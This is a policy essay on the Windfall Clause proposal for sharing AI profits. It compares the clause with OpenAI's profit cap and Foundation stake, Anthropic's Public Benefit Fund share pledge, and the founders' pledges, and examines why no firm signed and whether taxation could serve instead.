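Legal force did not determine which promises survived. OpenAI's profit cap and the AGI clause were both in contracts, and both disappeared, while Google acted on an unenforceable statement of intent. A contract protects each party from the other, but the parties can still agree to change it.

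A term's survival depended more on whether someone with the power to refuse a change wanted to keep it. Microsoft did not want to lose its rights at AGI, and OpenAI was willing to trade the clause for commercial freedom. The profit cap was meant to benefit the nonprofit, but the nonprofit controlled a company that needed more capital, and the investors who could supply it wanted the cap removed. Once Google owned DeepMind, it was on both sides of their agreement.

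The best evidence comes from OpenAI's restructuring, in which the nonprofit kept control but the profit cap was removed. OpenAI had wanted to give up both, but the two attorneys general made continued nonprofit control a condition of letting the deal proceed. They did not make the same demand about the cap. Microsoft, which wanted its share of OpenAI's revenue, also kept the same percentage when the AGI clause ended, although it had to accept a limit on the total.

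Lévesque found that the leading AI companies choose money over mission when the two conflict, whatever their legal structure. The loss of the profit cap fits that conclusion. The survival of nonprofit control is a partial exception, and it required public officials with the power to object.

The Microsoft clause may also have been easier to abandon because its trigger was uncertain, since AGI is much harder to identify than a sale of shares. But OpenAI's cap used ordinary sums of money and did not last either. Cost is another possible explanation, because Google's 1% was cheap, while OpenAI's cap could have cost its investors hundreds of billions of dollars. There are too few cases to separate the effect of a willing enforcer from the effect of a low cost.

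Renegotiation can be justified. If OpenAI had kept the cap and lost its funding, a competitor with no cap might have earned the profits instead, and the nonprofit could have ended up with nothing. A promise that covers several decades needs some way to adapt, but the firm will usually have the best argument for changing the terms just when the promise is about to become expensive.

This makes the choice of distributor more important to the Windfall Clause than the wording of the promise. A distributor that depends on the firm for its budget, shares its directors or hopes for early donations would be tempted to accept a smaller claim in return for money now. A safer distributor would have its own income and would need approval from an outside body, such as a court or an attorney general, to agree to a reduction.

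American cities already use contracts of this kind on a small scale. When a local government subsidises a privately owned sports arena, the contract sometimes gives the public a benefit if the owner later sells the team for a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues note that people in that business also call this a "windfall clause". The city has paid for its claim, and its voters would notice if it gave the money up. But even a city might waive its share if the owner threatened to move the team.

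## Pledging shares instead of future profits

A distributor with its own income could more easily refuse a bad renegotiation, and giving it shares in the company at the start is one way to provide that income.

If a firm gives the distributor 5% of its shares, the other owners lose 5% of the company that day. The distributor's stake then gains value whenever the company does, and no later board has to decide to hand over cash. A promise of future profits, by contrast, costs the firm almost nothing until the year it has to honour the promise, when it becomes expensive.

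Shares also avoid some of the problems with using profit as the trigger. A company that reinvests everything may report no profit, but its shares will rise if the investments are good. Greenman's example of a division sold to firm B would be less of a threat, because a distributor that owned shares in firm A would receive shares in B like A's other shareholders. The distributor could also sue A's directors for disloyalty, because directors owe shareholders a duty of loyalty.

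But shareholders have no right to a dividend. A board can keep profits in the business for decades, and insiders can take much of the money as pay. The distributor would then have to sell shares to raise cash. The distributor's percentage stake also shrinks whenever the firm issues shares to others.

### Bonds that convert into shares

The 2020 Oxford report sketched a cautious version of this idea, in which the firm would give the distributor bonds that convert into non-voting shares once the firm reached a set level of success. This was meant to address the worry that a signatory would find it harder to raise money than its rivals. Investors would own as much of the company as before until the conversion, and afterwards the firm would not have to find hundreds of billions of dollars in cash each year.

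Suppose a firm has 900 shares and its bond converts into 100 new ones. The distributor would then own 10% of the firm and have a claim to 10% of whatever it paid out. That is close to the 9.8% of profit that the $5 trillion firm would owe under the sample schedule. (The calculations in this section are the author's own.)

The bond makes the obligation easier to pay but not much cheaper. Investors who expect to lose a tenth of a windfall will pay less for their shares, whether the company has to pay a bill or issue new shares.

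A single conversion point would also cause a sudden loss for the other owners. If the bond converted when the company was worth $10 trillion, their shares would fall in value from $10 trillion to $9 trillion. The company would have to grow to about $11.1 trillion before the owners recovered that loss, so they would have a reason to keep its value just below $10 trillion. Several small conversions would reduce this problem.

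Until it converts, a bond also offers less protection than a share. If firm A spun off its best division to its shareholders, the bondholder would not automatically receive anything. Commercial convertible bonds usually have terms that adjust the conversion when a company splits its shares or spins off a subsidiary, and the drafters could copy those terms.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

In *Investing in the public benefit*, published on 18 October 2026, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, such as workers affected by AI. Anthropic ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving.

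A month later, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. By then it had put 846.84 million shares into the fund, according to the 日本時事新聞 report *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026). Since the commitment depended on stockholder approval, the transfer implies stockholders agreed. The report gives the offering price as the baseline and describes each addition as "up to" 2%, so the board could choose a smaller amount.

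Anthropic (2026) set that price at $83 a share, which made the fund's shares worth about $70.3 billion and the whole company about $1.4 trillion. Under the sample windfall schedule, a firm would need a profit of about $1.56 trillion to owe $70.3 billion for 2026, far more than Anthropic's entire revenue. A pledge of shares can therefore set aside a large sum long before a pledge of profits yields anything.

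However, the $70.3 billion is an estimate of what investors would pay, and it changes every trading day. Zinner (2026) reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, which added about $5 billion to the value of the fund's holding. The fund also could not sell all its shares at once without pushing down the price, because it holds about three quarters as many shares as Anthropic sold in the public offering.

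### What a tenfold rise would bring

The size of the later additions depends on how Anthropic counts a 50% rise. It could measure each one from the last step, so that the thresholds compound. The first would come at $124.50 a share, the second at $186.75, and the fifth at about $630. A tenfold rise, to $830, would pass five thresholds:

5% + (5 × 2%) = 15%

Anthropic could instead measure every step against the original price. The thresholds would then be $41.50 apart, and a tenfold rise would pass eighteen of them:

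5% + (18 × 2%) = 41%

If Anthropic were then worth $14.1 trillion, the fund would hold about $2.1 trillion by the first method and $5.8 trillion by the second. These figures are correct only if the board always adds the full 2%, the fund keeps all its shares, and each addition raises the fund's stake by two percentage points. If Anthropic created new shares for each addition, they would slightly dilute the fund's existing shares, and the fund would own about 14% and 34% of the company, respectively.

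The wording of the announcement fits the second method better, since it refers to increases above one baseline. But that method gives implausible results at higher prices. By the time Anthropic was worth about $32 trillion, roughly the value of a firm earning a windfall, the fund would own about 90% of it, or 60% after dilution. Under the compounding method, the fund would own 19%. Few boards would intend to give away most of their company, so compounding seems more likely, unless the directors expect to use their discretion to stop.

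It also matters whether the trigger is the company's value, as in Anthropic's announcement, or its share price, as in the Japanese report. If Anthropic issued 10% more shares at the market price, the cash it received would raise its value by about 10%, but its share price would stay the same. The increase would count as growth under a trigger based on total value, so share price is the better measure for a company that expects to raise a lot of money.

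Whichever method applies, the board does not have to add anything. American courts generally refuse to enforce a promise when the person who made it is entirely free to choose whether to keep it. The percentages therefore indicate what the fund could receive, but only the first 5% is a firm commitment.

### A fund that belongs to the company

Even the first 5% has not gone to anyone outside Anthropic. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Consolidated accounts normally treat shares held by a company's subsidiary much like shares the company has bought back. If Anthropic closed the fund and cancelled the shares, the other owners would hold the same percentage of the company as they did before the fund received them. They permanently lose part of the company only when the fund gives the shares away, or sells them and gives away the money.

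This removes much of the advantage of pledging shares. Someone at Anthropic or appointed by it still has to decide to give up something valuable, just as a signatory's board would have to decide to pay the distributor.

The company might also need the money later. Zinner puts the payments due under Anthropic's contracts in the year after September 2026 at about $70.7 billion, almost exactly the value of the fund's shares at the offering price. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, so it is in no immediate difficulty. But a company short of cash would be tempted to sell the fund's shares, and could do so unless the fund's rules prevented it.

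For the Associated Press report *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) asked several specialists about the structure. Katherina Rosqueta, who directs a philanthropy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, said an LLC could use its resources more flexibly. Private foundations must distribute at least 5% of their endowment each year, which for a fund of this size would be about $3.5 billion, enough to give 100,000 displaced workers $35,000 each. An LLC has no such minimum and has to disclose less. Anthropic can claim a tax deduction only when the shares reach a public charity.

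There is a good reason to accept some of these drawbacks. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the AP that an LLC could make payments to individuals that an American charity could not. If AI put large numbers of people out of work, direct payments might be the fastest way to help them. But Mittendorf called spending outside ordinary charity a "gray area" because it was less clear how the public benefited. He described the announcement as a sign of what Anthropic intended to do later. Anthropic has since moved shares into the fund, which answers part of his criticism, but it still owns them.

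Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment and recommended giving to existing effective nonprofits. He warned against the "arrogance" of earlier technology magnates who assumed that professional success made them wise donors, and said he would wait for evidence before getting excited. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, accused Anthropic of "playing games" by courting public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure. Both men were reacting to an announcement that left out most of the details. Anthropic said it would explain the fund's structure and governance in the following months.

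### Who decides on the additions

Anthropic's unusual governance makes its board's discretion somewhat less worrying than that of an ordinary company's directors. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The trust elects a majority of the directors, four of the seven according to Zinner, through a special class of share that carries no claim on profits. A board that answers mainly to these trustees has less reason to protect shareholders from dilution.

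The founders choose the other three. A company they jointly own holds a single share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, sit on the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely and points out that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. The founders and many employees own Anthropic shares, so each addition to the fund would reduce their stakes. They may still support it, but even with the trust's majority on the board, people who would bear the cost have some influence over the decision.

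The trustees are not accountable to the public either. Zinner reports that the existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. The Oxford grant-making fund also risked having a self-selecting board, although this trust would influence the spending only through the directors it elects.

Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that being a public benefit corporation does not make the company directly accountable. An outsider who lost their job to AI could not sue Anthropic for leaving the fund at 5%.

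Some shareholders could try to sue, since the $2 million stake that Delaware law requires for such a suit came to about 24,100 shares at the offering price. But they would find it very hard to win because Anthropic had told everyone the additions were optional. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) similarly found that the company's filing left it "wiggle room" on its public promise.

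### How investors reacted

The share sale offers some evidence on whether a pledge frightens investors away, the worry behind the Oxford bonds. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told the AP that announcing the fund beforehand helped potential investors "know what they're buying". Two days before the listing, Anthropic expected to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It sold 1.127 billion shares at $83, including those the underwriters bought through their option to buy more.

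A pledge of 5% therefore did not prevent one of the largest share sales ever. The price might have been higher without the pledge, and investors had little reason to worry about additions to it that the board could refuse. A binding promise to reach 41%, held by an independent body, would have been a much harder test.

Anthropic already has non-voting shares like those in the Oxford sketch. They carry the same claim on profits as its ordinary shares but no general vote. Amazon and Google hold large stakes in this form, and seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of these shares alongside the public offering. A distributor could own such shares without raising the question of who would control the company.

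### The founders' personal pledges

Anthropic's seven co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth (Gamboa, 2026, *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*). These are personal promises about the founders' own property. They do not dilute other shareholders, and the company's board has no power over them.

The two kinds of promise are easy to confuse because Anthropic combines them when it says that about 20% of its shares will go to the public good. The fund holds only 5%. The other 15% or so, worth about $211 billion at the offering price, comes from the founders' pledges and other commitments.

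Such pledges can be legally binding, like those of Founders Pledge members, or purely moral, like the Giving Pledge. Either way, the founders would normally choose who receives the money. A founder with $10 billion who pledges 80% keeps $2 billion and decides where the other $8 billion goes. If founders value that control almost as much as wealth, as Larks thought many rich people would, the pledge would do little to reduce the rewards of winning an AI race.

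Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research organisation, doubted that any AI company would voluntarily set aside enough for everyone affected. "The fox can't guard the henhouse," she told Gamboa, arguing that the public should decide what the companies owe. Her objection applies especially to personal pledges, because no public body helps to choose the recipients. But a founder's gift to an independent charity would at least take the money out of the company's control, unlike a transfer of shares to Anthropic's own subsidiary.

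### The OpenAI Foundation's stake and warrant

OpenAI gave its shares to a separate legal body, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The foundation's 26% stake, which replaced its claim under the profit caps, was worth around $130 billion at the restructuring in October 2025. The foundation also received a warrant, a conditional right to more shares. OpenAI said the warrant would give the foundation "significant" additional equity if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years, but did not say how many shares.

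The stake is a stronger commitment than Anthropic's fund because the foundation already owns it. OpenAI's board cannot take it back or decide each year whether to pay. The foundation must spend the money on its charitable purpose, and attorneys general can sue its directors if they misuse it. Like any shareholder, though, the foundation will own a smaller percentage if OpenAI issues new shares to others.

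The foundation's shares have not yet led to spending on a similar scale. Pollard and Grantham-Philips report that it committed $1 billion in 2026, less than 1% of what its stake was worth at the restructuring. Shares in a private company are hard to sell in large amounts, so OpenAI's planned public offering in 2027 should allow the foundation to spend faster.

The warrant is the part that most resembles a windfall clause, since it pays only after extraordinary growth. A tenfold rise over 15 years, or about 16.6% a year, would take OpenAI's value from $500 billion to $5 trillion, ignoring new shares. If investors valued the company at 25 times its annual profit, it would then be earning about $200 billion a year, far less than 1% of world output. The warrant could therefore pay out well before OpenAI earned a windfall in the Oxford sense.

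Outsiders cannot tell how much the warrant is worth without knowing how many shares it covers. For example, if OpenAI had 100 shares, the foundation owned 26 of them, and the warrant gave it 10 new shares for free, its stake would rise from 26% to 32.7%. At a company value of $5 trillion, this would transfer about $336 billion from the other shareholders to the foundation. If the warrant added only one share, the transfer would be about $37 billion. A prospectus for a public offering would normally have to describe the warrant, so the terms should become clearer when OpenAI files one.

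The single threshold creates the same problem as a bond that converts all at once. In the first example, the other shareholders would be better off if the price rose slightly less than tenfold than if it rose slightly more, so they could gain hundreds of billions of dollars if the company delayed good news until after the test. An average price over a year or two would be harder to manipulate than the price on one day, and a gradual scale would remove most of the reason to try.

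The 15-year wait is a greater weakness. If OpenAI's share price rose twentyfold by 2030 and many people lost their jobs, the warrant would bring the foundation nothing until 2040. If the shares then fell back below the threshold, it might never pay. But the wait also prevents a short-lived bubble from triggering a huge transfer. The foundation could sell some of its existing shares to help people sooner, so the warrant matters mainly as extra money if OpenAI stays extremely valuable.

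Even then, the public's share would grow much less than it would have under the original profit caps. If the company were worth $50 trillion, a 26% stake would be worth $13 trillion, plus the value of the warrant. Under the caps, almost every extra dollar would eventually have gone to the nonprofit.

### Who could insist on the shares

The table assesses these promises using the questions that arise for the Windfall Clause. The answers for Anthropic assume that the fund's internal rules give outsiders no rights.

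| Promise | What triggers it | Who has the claim | Who could sue | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Annual profit above a share of world output | The distributor | The distributor | The firm and the distributor together |
| Anthropic's first 5% | Stockholder approval | A fund that Anthropic owns | Shareholders, with little chance of success | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's additions | A 50% rise in value, if the board agrees | Nobody | Shareholders, with even less chance | Anthropic's board |
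| Founders' 80% | Set by each founder | Charities, if a founder has signed a contract | Those charities | Each founder, unless a contract prevents it |
| OpenAI Foundation's 26% | None, since it already owns the shares | The foundation | The foundation, or an attorney general acting for the public | The foundation, by selling or exchanging shares |
| OpenAI's warrant | A more than tenfold price rise after 15 years | The foundation | The foundation, or an attorney general if its directors failed to act | OpenAI and the foundation together |

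OpenAI's arrangement is legally much firmer, but its strength depends on whether the foundation is willing to use its rights. The foundation and the company have almost the same directors, so they could agree to exchange the warrant for something less valuable, much as the nonprofit gave up its claim above the profit caps. An attorney general could object that the foundation was selling its property for too little, but that would be hard to prove because the warrant's value depends on a share price many years away.

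Anthropic could close most of the gap by giving the fund's shares to an independent body and making the additions automatic. But it would then lose the flexibility it cited as its reason for choosing an LLC, and it could no longer correct a body that spent the money badly. As a compromise, it could keep the LLC but give an outsider, such as a charity or a contract plaintiff, the right to block any use of the shares for the company's own benefit.

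An independent owner would still have to decide when to sell. If Anthropic's fund had sold all its shares at the offering price, it would have had $70 billion to spend immediately but would have missed a further $633 billion if the price later rose tenfold. If it kept them all, it could help people only by giving away the shares themselves, and it would lose money whenever a new safety rule reduced the company's expected profits. A fund meant to protect the public from AI would therefore have a financial reason to oppose AI regulation. Selling a fixed percentage each year would provide some money early and gradually reduce that conflict, but would leave the fund with a smaller share of any windfall.

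## Why no firm is known to have signed

No AI developer is known to have signed the Windfall Clause or a version of it, although the proposal had ties to the industry. OpenAI was one of the five organisations that funded the 2020 report, which gave an OpenAI email address for its lead author, O'Keefe.

The only known first-hand account of how firms reacted comes from O'Keefe's talk of 23 June 2019. Asked whether he had spoken to companies that might earn a windfall, O'Keefe said the team had done nothing formal but had pitched the idea "at a few places" and received "generally positive reactions". He did not name the companies. He also said the clause would become a "flagship policy investigation" with OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups. The announcement of the full report, *FHI Report*, promised work with both over the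 following months. No contract for firms to sign seems to have come of it.

No leader of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Anthropic is known to have commented on the clause by name, so outsiders cannot tell whether these companies rejected it or never seriously considered it. In 2020, the Future of Life Institute suggested to O'Keefe that no firm with a realistic chance of a windfall would sign. He replied that "if that's the case, then that's the case". He hoped that people in the companies would feel a responsibility to share, and thought he could do little else.

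### What a firm could expect to gain

O'Keefe and colleagues thought a firm that signed would recover the cost through goodwill, cheaper recruitment and a lower risk of hostile regulation or seizure. These benefits would begin on the day of signing, while the payments might be decades away. Even if the benefits and payments were equal in size, the firm would gain by signing because it could use the money in the meantime.

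As evidence that goodwill would benefit a firm that signed, *The Windfall Clause* cited studies in which companies with good records on social responsibility also did better financially. The causation may run both ways, since profitable companies can afford more good works. David Vogel, a political scientist also cited in the report, thought that social responsibility made business sense only for firms that build their brand on it and firms that activists have targeted or might target. A large AI developer could easily belong to the second group. But the goodwill depends on people believing that the firm will pay, which the report called "a challenging bar to meet".

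OpenAI's experience suggests that making a promise can also lose a firm goodwill later. After the company removed its profit cap, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that he did not expect it to honour the warrant it had given its foundation either. A firm that never made the first promise would not have faced that criticism. But the criticism came in 2025, so it cannot explain why no firm signed in 2020.

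The evidence on recruitment is weaker than it looks. Besides Nyborg and Zhang's finding of 38% lower wages, O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which executives in alcohol, gambling and tobacco earned about 30% more than others. Both studies compare overall reputations, so they don't measure the effect of one extra promise. Pay in AI was also very high. The report's endnotes give $300,000 to $500,000 as typical for specialists at top technology companies, and cite a 2018 *New York Times* article about researchers earning more than $1 million "even at a nonprofit". Those researchers might still have accepted less than they could have earned elsewhere.

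Employees had influence over their companies. In 2018 Google stopped competing for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles, and the Tech Workers Coalition credited pressure from staff. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that employees' enthusiasm would probably strongly influence whether firms adopted the clause. No staff campaign for it is on record. One likely reason is that many employees of AI developers hold shares. Refusing a military contract costs an engineer little, but the clause would take part of the windfall that makes those shares attractive.

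The political argument is the most convincing for a firm that expects a windfall. Suppose the $5 trillion firm of 2060 expected a 50% chance that a government would seize all of its profit. If it had signed, it would keep about 90% of the profit unless the government seized it. Signing would therefore raise the firm's expected profit if it cut the chance of seizure from 50% to below about 45%. O’Keefe and colleagues added that other countries expecting a share might object if the firm's home government nationalised it.

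In 2020, however, no government was threatening to seize AI profits. The report noted that American politicians of both parties often talked about wanting to help build the next Google. Its historical example, a cheque from Union Minière that was refused, is inconclusive because nobody learned whether the money would have prevented nationalisation. O'Keefe said he didn't think the effort had turned out well for the company.

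Ramiro, a commenter on *FHI Report*, suggested that shareholders might also want all the firms to insure one another, because any single firm is more likely to lose to a rival than to win. O'Keefe replied that others had shown interest in this, but that it might break competition law. The clause would not provide this insurance, because the winner would pay the public and not the losers' shareholders.

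Bova and colleagues found a different mutual benefit, a safer race, and argued that it addresses the worry that firms have little incentive to join. Their model assumes a clause that takes effect only when every competitor has joined. Nobody is known to have offered firms such a clause, so the lack of signatures doesn't refute the model.

### Nothing to sign

No firm has explained why it did not sign, so any account of the causes is partly guesswork. The lack of a finished contract is well documented. O'Keefe and colleagues called their payment schedule "a first attempt, not the commitment-ready form", and O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that he would be very surprised if it turned out to be the right one.

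The design was still changing after publication. In the comments on *FHI Report*, O'Keefe mentioned later advice that the firm should issue a special class of shares when it signed, to be held by a trust. These would rank below all its other shares and be worth little at first. O'Keefe wrote that this was probably the best way to avoid deterring new investors, but it was not in the report. A firm that wanted to sign in 2020 would have had to choose a design, write the terms and find or create a distributor.

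Legal work on the clause later stopped. Bridge shelved his project in 2023 because of other research commitments, and the Future of Humanity Institute closed the following year. Firms had already had three years to respond by 2023, so neither event can explain why they hadn't done so earlier. Their lack of response may even have contributed to the end of the legal work, since a firm that wanted a contract could have paid lawyers to finish one.

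The lack of a template contract is a weak explanation by itself. OpenAI had no template when it wrote its profit cap into agreements with investors in 2019. O'Keefe also invited start-ups to combine existing precedents into their own "pseudo-windfall clause", which they could have done without a finished contract from the Oxford team, but there is no record that any did.

### A promise too remote to earn credit

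Ramiro had also asked some accountants how a firm would report the promise. They thought it would probably count as a contingent liability with only a remote chance of payment. Under the international accounting standard IAS 37, the firm would not have to put it on the balance sheet or mention it in the annual report. He therefore saw no reason for a company not to sign at once, though he suspected a flaw in his reasoning that he couldn't find.

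The flaw may be that the promise is too remote for most people to reward, just as it is too remote for accountants to record. Gilead's cash gifts in 2015 paid for things people could see. A firm that signed the clause in 2019 would have taken on a larger expected cost and might have had no results to show the public until 2060.

Firms that thought this way would prefer promises that were clearly valuable when made, as the later ones were. Anthropic's fund and the OpenAI Foundation's stake were both worth a great deal from the start. Transformer reported that the foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment.

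The Windfall Clause solved no immediate problem for anyone who might have signed it. In 2019, OpenAI adopted its profit cap and Microsoft accepted the AGI clause even though both terms had remote triggers. Those terms also solved problems that OpenAI had that year. The cap let a nonprofit raise money from investors, and the AGI clause let it sell its technology without giving up control of whatever came later.

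### The colossus objection

Signing might also have embarrassed a firm. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, raised this problem in an unpublished 2019 paper that O'Keefe and colleagues discuss. A signature could suggest that the firm saw a realistic chance of becoming a "colossal" company within a few decades, which the report calls the Colossus Claim. Critics might dismiss the claim as hype, and politicians might take it seriously and watch the firm more closely. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, O'Keefe compared signing to Boeing announcing that if it ever built a Death Star, it would use it only for good, which would make people wonder why Boeing was talking about a Death Star.

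The report responds that a willingness to sign is evidence against an imminent windfall. This is logical, but it would do little to reassure a company raising money from investors who hope for one. The report also accepts that the public might not follow the logic.

If embarrassment had been the main obstacle, firms that already talked about enormous success should have been the most willing to sign, but OpenAI was one of them and did not. In March 2019 its co-founder Greg Brockman wrote, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that success would create "orders of magnitude more value than any existing company". Reluctance to predict enormous success is a more plausible explanation for Google. The US Justice Department sued it in October 2020 for illegally maintaining a monopoly, which gave it a good reason not to forecast its dominance. There is no direct evidence that anyone at Google thought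 about the clause in these terms.

### Firms preferred their own structures

Some developers had their own plans for sharing the benefits of AI before the Oxford report. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes a 2015 message in which Sam Altman proposed an AI project whose technology "belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit", and whose staff would be paid as if they had joined a start-up. By 2020 OpenAI had a nonprofit and a profit cap, and O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that this structure was similar in many ways to the clause. OpenAI's directors may have felt that they had already done what the report recommended.

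The Windfall Clause would have given an outsider the right to sue. OpenAI's foundation, by contrast, shares nearly all its directors with the company, and Anthropic owns the fund that holds its pledged shares. These arrangements are close to what a firm would choose if it wanted to look generous without losing control, since it could make large promises and keep power over whoever received the money.

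The companies' actions show a preference for control, but the idea that this preference kept them from signing the clause is an inference. O'Keefe and colleagues were willing to let firms influence the spending, and they left the choice of distributor to negotiation. A company that did not want an independent distributor could have asked for different terms. Neither the companies nor O'Keefe and colleagues have said that any did.

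### Nobody with leverage asked

O'Keefe preferred voluntary commitments to legislation. In his replies on *FHI Report*, he argued that only a few companies had to agree, that they would get more credit for acting voluntarily, and that a company's promise was easier to make permanent than a law. These are sensible reasons, but a voluntary clause depended on persuading companies that would lose nothing they already had by declining.

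Several of the precedents in the Oxford report gave firms a stronger reason to take part. The Forest Stewardship Council and Fair Trade let companies that follow their rules label products with a mark that some customers look for. In the informal "5 percent club" of the 1960s and 1970s, leading American firms gave away 5% of their pre-tax earnings, and each could see that others were doing the same. AI developers had no similar mark to earn or group of peers to join.

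Larks objected on the forum to calling the clause voluntary, because a public campaign could make firms feel they had to sign even if they saw no benefit in it. The clause might have succeeded that way, but no large campaign followed.

OpenAI did accept conditions from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could challenge its restructuring, but these did not include a limit on investors' returns or a windfall clause. This explanation and the preference for control fit the record best, and they are compatible, since a company that prefers to control its own giving will usually do so unless someone can force it to do otherwise.

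### The timing problem

Even a well-organised campaign would have faced the problem that the clause becomes more expensive as a firm's prospects improve. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that "the clock is ticking", and O'Keefe later said that every passing year made signing costlier and therefore less likely. The benefits don't grow at the same rate, because customers and job applicants have no obvious reason to value the promise a hundred times as much when its expected cost is a hundred times as high.

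A developer with 5,000 employees who earn $400,000 each would have a payroll of $2 billion a year. The table converts the expected costs calculated earlier by the Oxford method into equal yearly sums at 10%, so that they can be compared with savings on pay.

| Chance of a windfall | Expected cost of signing | Equivalent yearly cost | Share of payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, starting in 41 years | $649 million | $65 million | 3% |
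| 10%, starting in 41 years | $6.5 billion | $649 million | 32% |
| 1%, starting in 5 years | $29 billion | $2.9 billion | 144% |
| 10%, starting in 5 years | $288 billion | $28.8 billion | 1,441% |

In the first row, signing would pay if it let the firm cut wages by a little over 3%, which is at least conceivable. In the second, the firm would need to cut wages by almost the full 38% from Nyborg and Zhang's study. In the last two, it could not recover the cost even if it paid no wages at all.

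The firms most willing to sign would be those least likely to pay. If every developer signed while each had only a small chance of a windfall, the clause would bind whichever of them eventually earned one, but the windfall might go to a company founded later. Anthropic, for example, was founded in 2021, a year after the report came out, so it would not have been bound even if every AI developer had signed in 2020.

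Protection from seizure is the exception. This benefit grows along with the cost of signing, because a government can seize a windfall only if there is one. The firm that needed to cut its risk of seizure from 50% to 45% would need the same reduction whether its chance of a windfall was 1% or 50%. A likely winner might therefore still sign late to reduce the risk of seizure, though not to improve its reputation.

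### What the pledges of 2026 suggest

Likely winners do not always refuse costly promises. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, pledged 5% of its shares in October 2026. A month later, investors valued the company at about $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, the pledged shares were worth about $70 billion, more than a hundred times the expected cost of signing the clause in the Oxford example.

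The pledge may have cost Anthropic as much as signing the clause would have. Suppose half of Anthropic's value came from investors' hopes of a profit like that of the $5 trillion firm. The sample schedule would take about 10% of that profit, so signing would have reduced the company's value by roughly $70 billion, or about $140 billion if its whole value rested on such hopes. On these rough figures, cost alone does not seem to explain why Anthropic pledged shares but did not sign a windfall clause. Control is a better explanation, because the fund still belongs to Anthropic.

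The terms give some support to the timing problem. Anthropic committed itself to the first 5%, but its board can refuse the additions that would follow a large rise in the company's value, which are the part most like a windfall clause. OpenAI's warrant is a firmer promise that depends on great success, but OpenAI granted it in 2025 in a deal in which the nonprofit gave up a potentially much larger claim. Neither company has given an independent body a new, binding claim that grows with the company's success, without getting something in return.

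The pledge came shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, and Google announced its own 1% commitment when it filed to go public in 2004. A listing may be a good moment for such promises because the company has a reason to look responsible, and the founders and early investors can still settle the matter largely among themselves. Ramiro's comments on *FHI Report* also suggest that people who buy shares after a public promise have little reason to complain later, since they knew about it when they bought. After the listing, a new promise would take money from thousands of shareholders who had paid a price that did not allow for it.

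Two cases are weak evidence, and the timing of Anthropic's pledge does not prove its motive. Public pressure, the coming share sale and the founders' convictions would all have favored making the pledge. OpenAI's planned listing in 2027 will provide a third case. The OpenAI foundation, a large shareholder with a say in the company's decisions, could ask for a windfall clause before the sale.

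## From private promises to public claims on AI profits

The main alternative to the Windfall Clause is for governments to tax the windfall or own part of the companies that earn it. Governments can do either without waiting for a firm to volunteer.

### Taxing the windfall

O'Keefe and colleagues saw two clear advantages in taxation. Decisions by democratic institutions are often more legitimate than those of a private fund, and a state has far more power than a distributor to make a firm pay. The team did not intend the clause to prevent a tax, and a private contract could not do so anyway.

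A tax could also raise more. The American federal rate of 21% would take $1.05 trillion from the $5 trillion firm of 2060 if all its profit were taxable in the United States, more than twice the $488 billion it would owe under the clause. (The calculations in this section are the author's own.)

The Oxford team's first argument for the clause is political. In 2020 they did not think governments would agree to tax an AI windfall and share it around the world. A company, however, can decide on its own to give money away, and would get more credit for a gift than for a tax payment.

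They also expected a tax to become harder to pass once a firm had a windfall to spend on lobbying. Yet they warned that public anger might lead a government to seize the profits. They acknowledged the tension between these predictions, and answered that the fight would waste resources whoever won. But if voters would probably win, the public loses less by waiting for a tax.

Their best argument concerns people in other countries. A government that taxes a windfall will spend most of the money on its own citizens, and the countries most likely to host such a company are already rich. Other countries would have to find their own ways to tax the company, and some would fail. Rich countries' record on foreign aid supports this argument. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) note in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded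 the United Nations aid target of 0.7% of national income.

O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that it was "somewhat unclear" whether the Windfall Clause was better than a tax, and said they were open to any tax that achieved the same goals.

### When a tax should replace the clause

A firm that owed both a windfall tax and the clause payment might have to pay too much. The Oxford report tentatively recommends letting an appropriate tax replace some or all of the payment. A well-designed global tax with broad legitimacy should qualify, but a badly planned national tax should not replace a global clause that works.

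That distinction would be hard to write into a contract decades in advance, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the signatory petition for release once the tax exists. An independent global body with legal and ethical expertise could then judge whether the tax was good enough.

The firm would owe the tax whatever the body decided, so it would gain from every successful petition, even if the tax was a poor one. The distributor would need the right to argue against these petitions. The report does not say who would appoint the judges, which matters because governments would want their own taxes to qualify.

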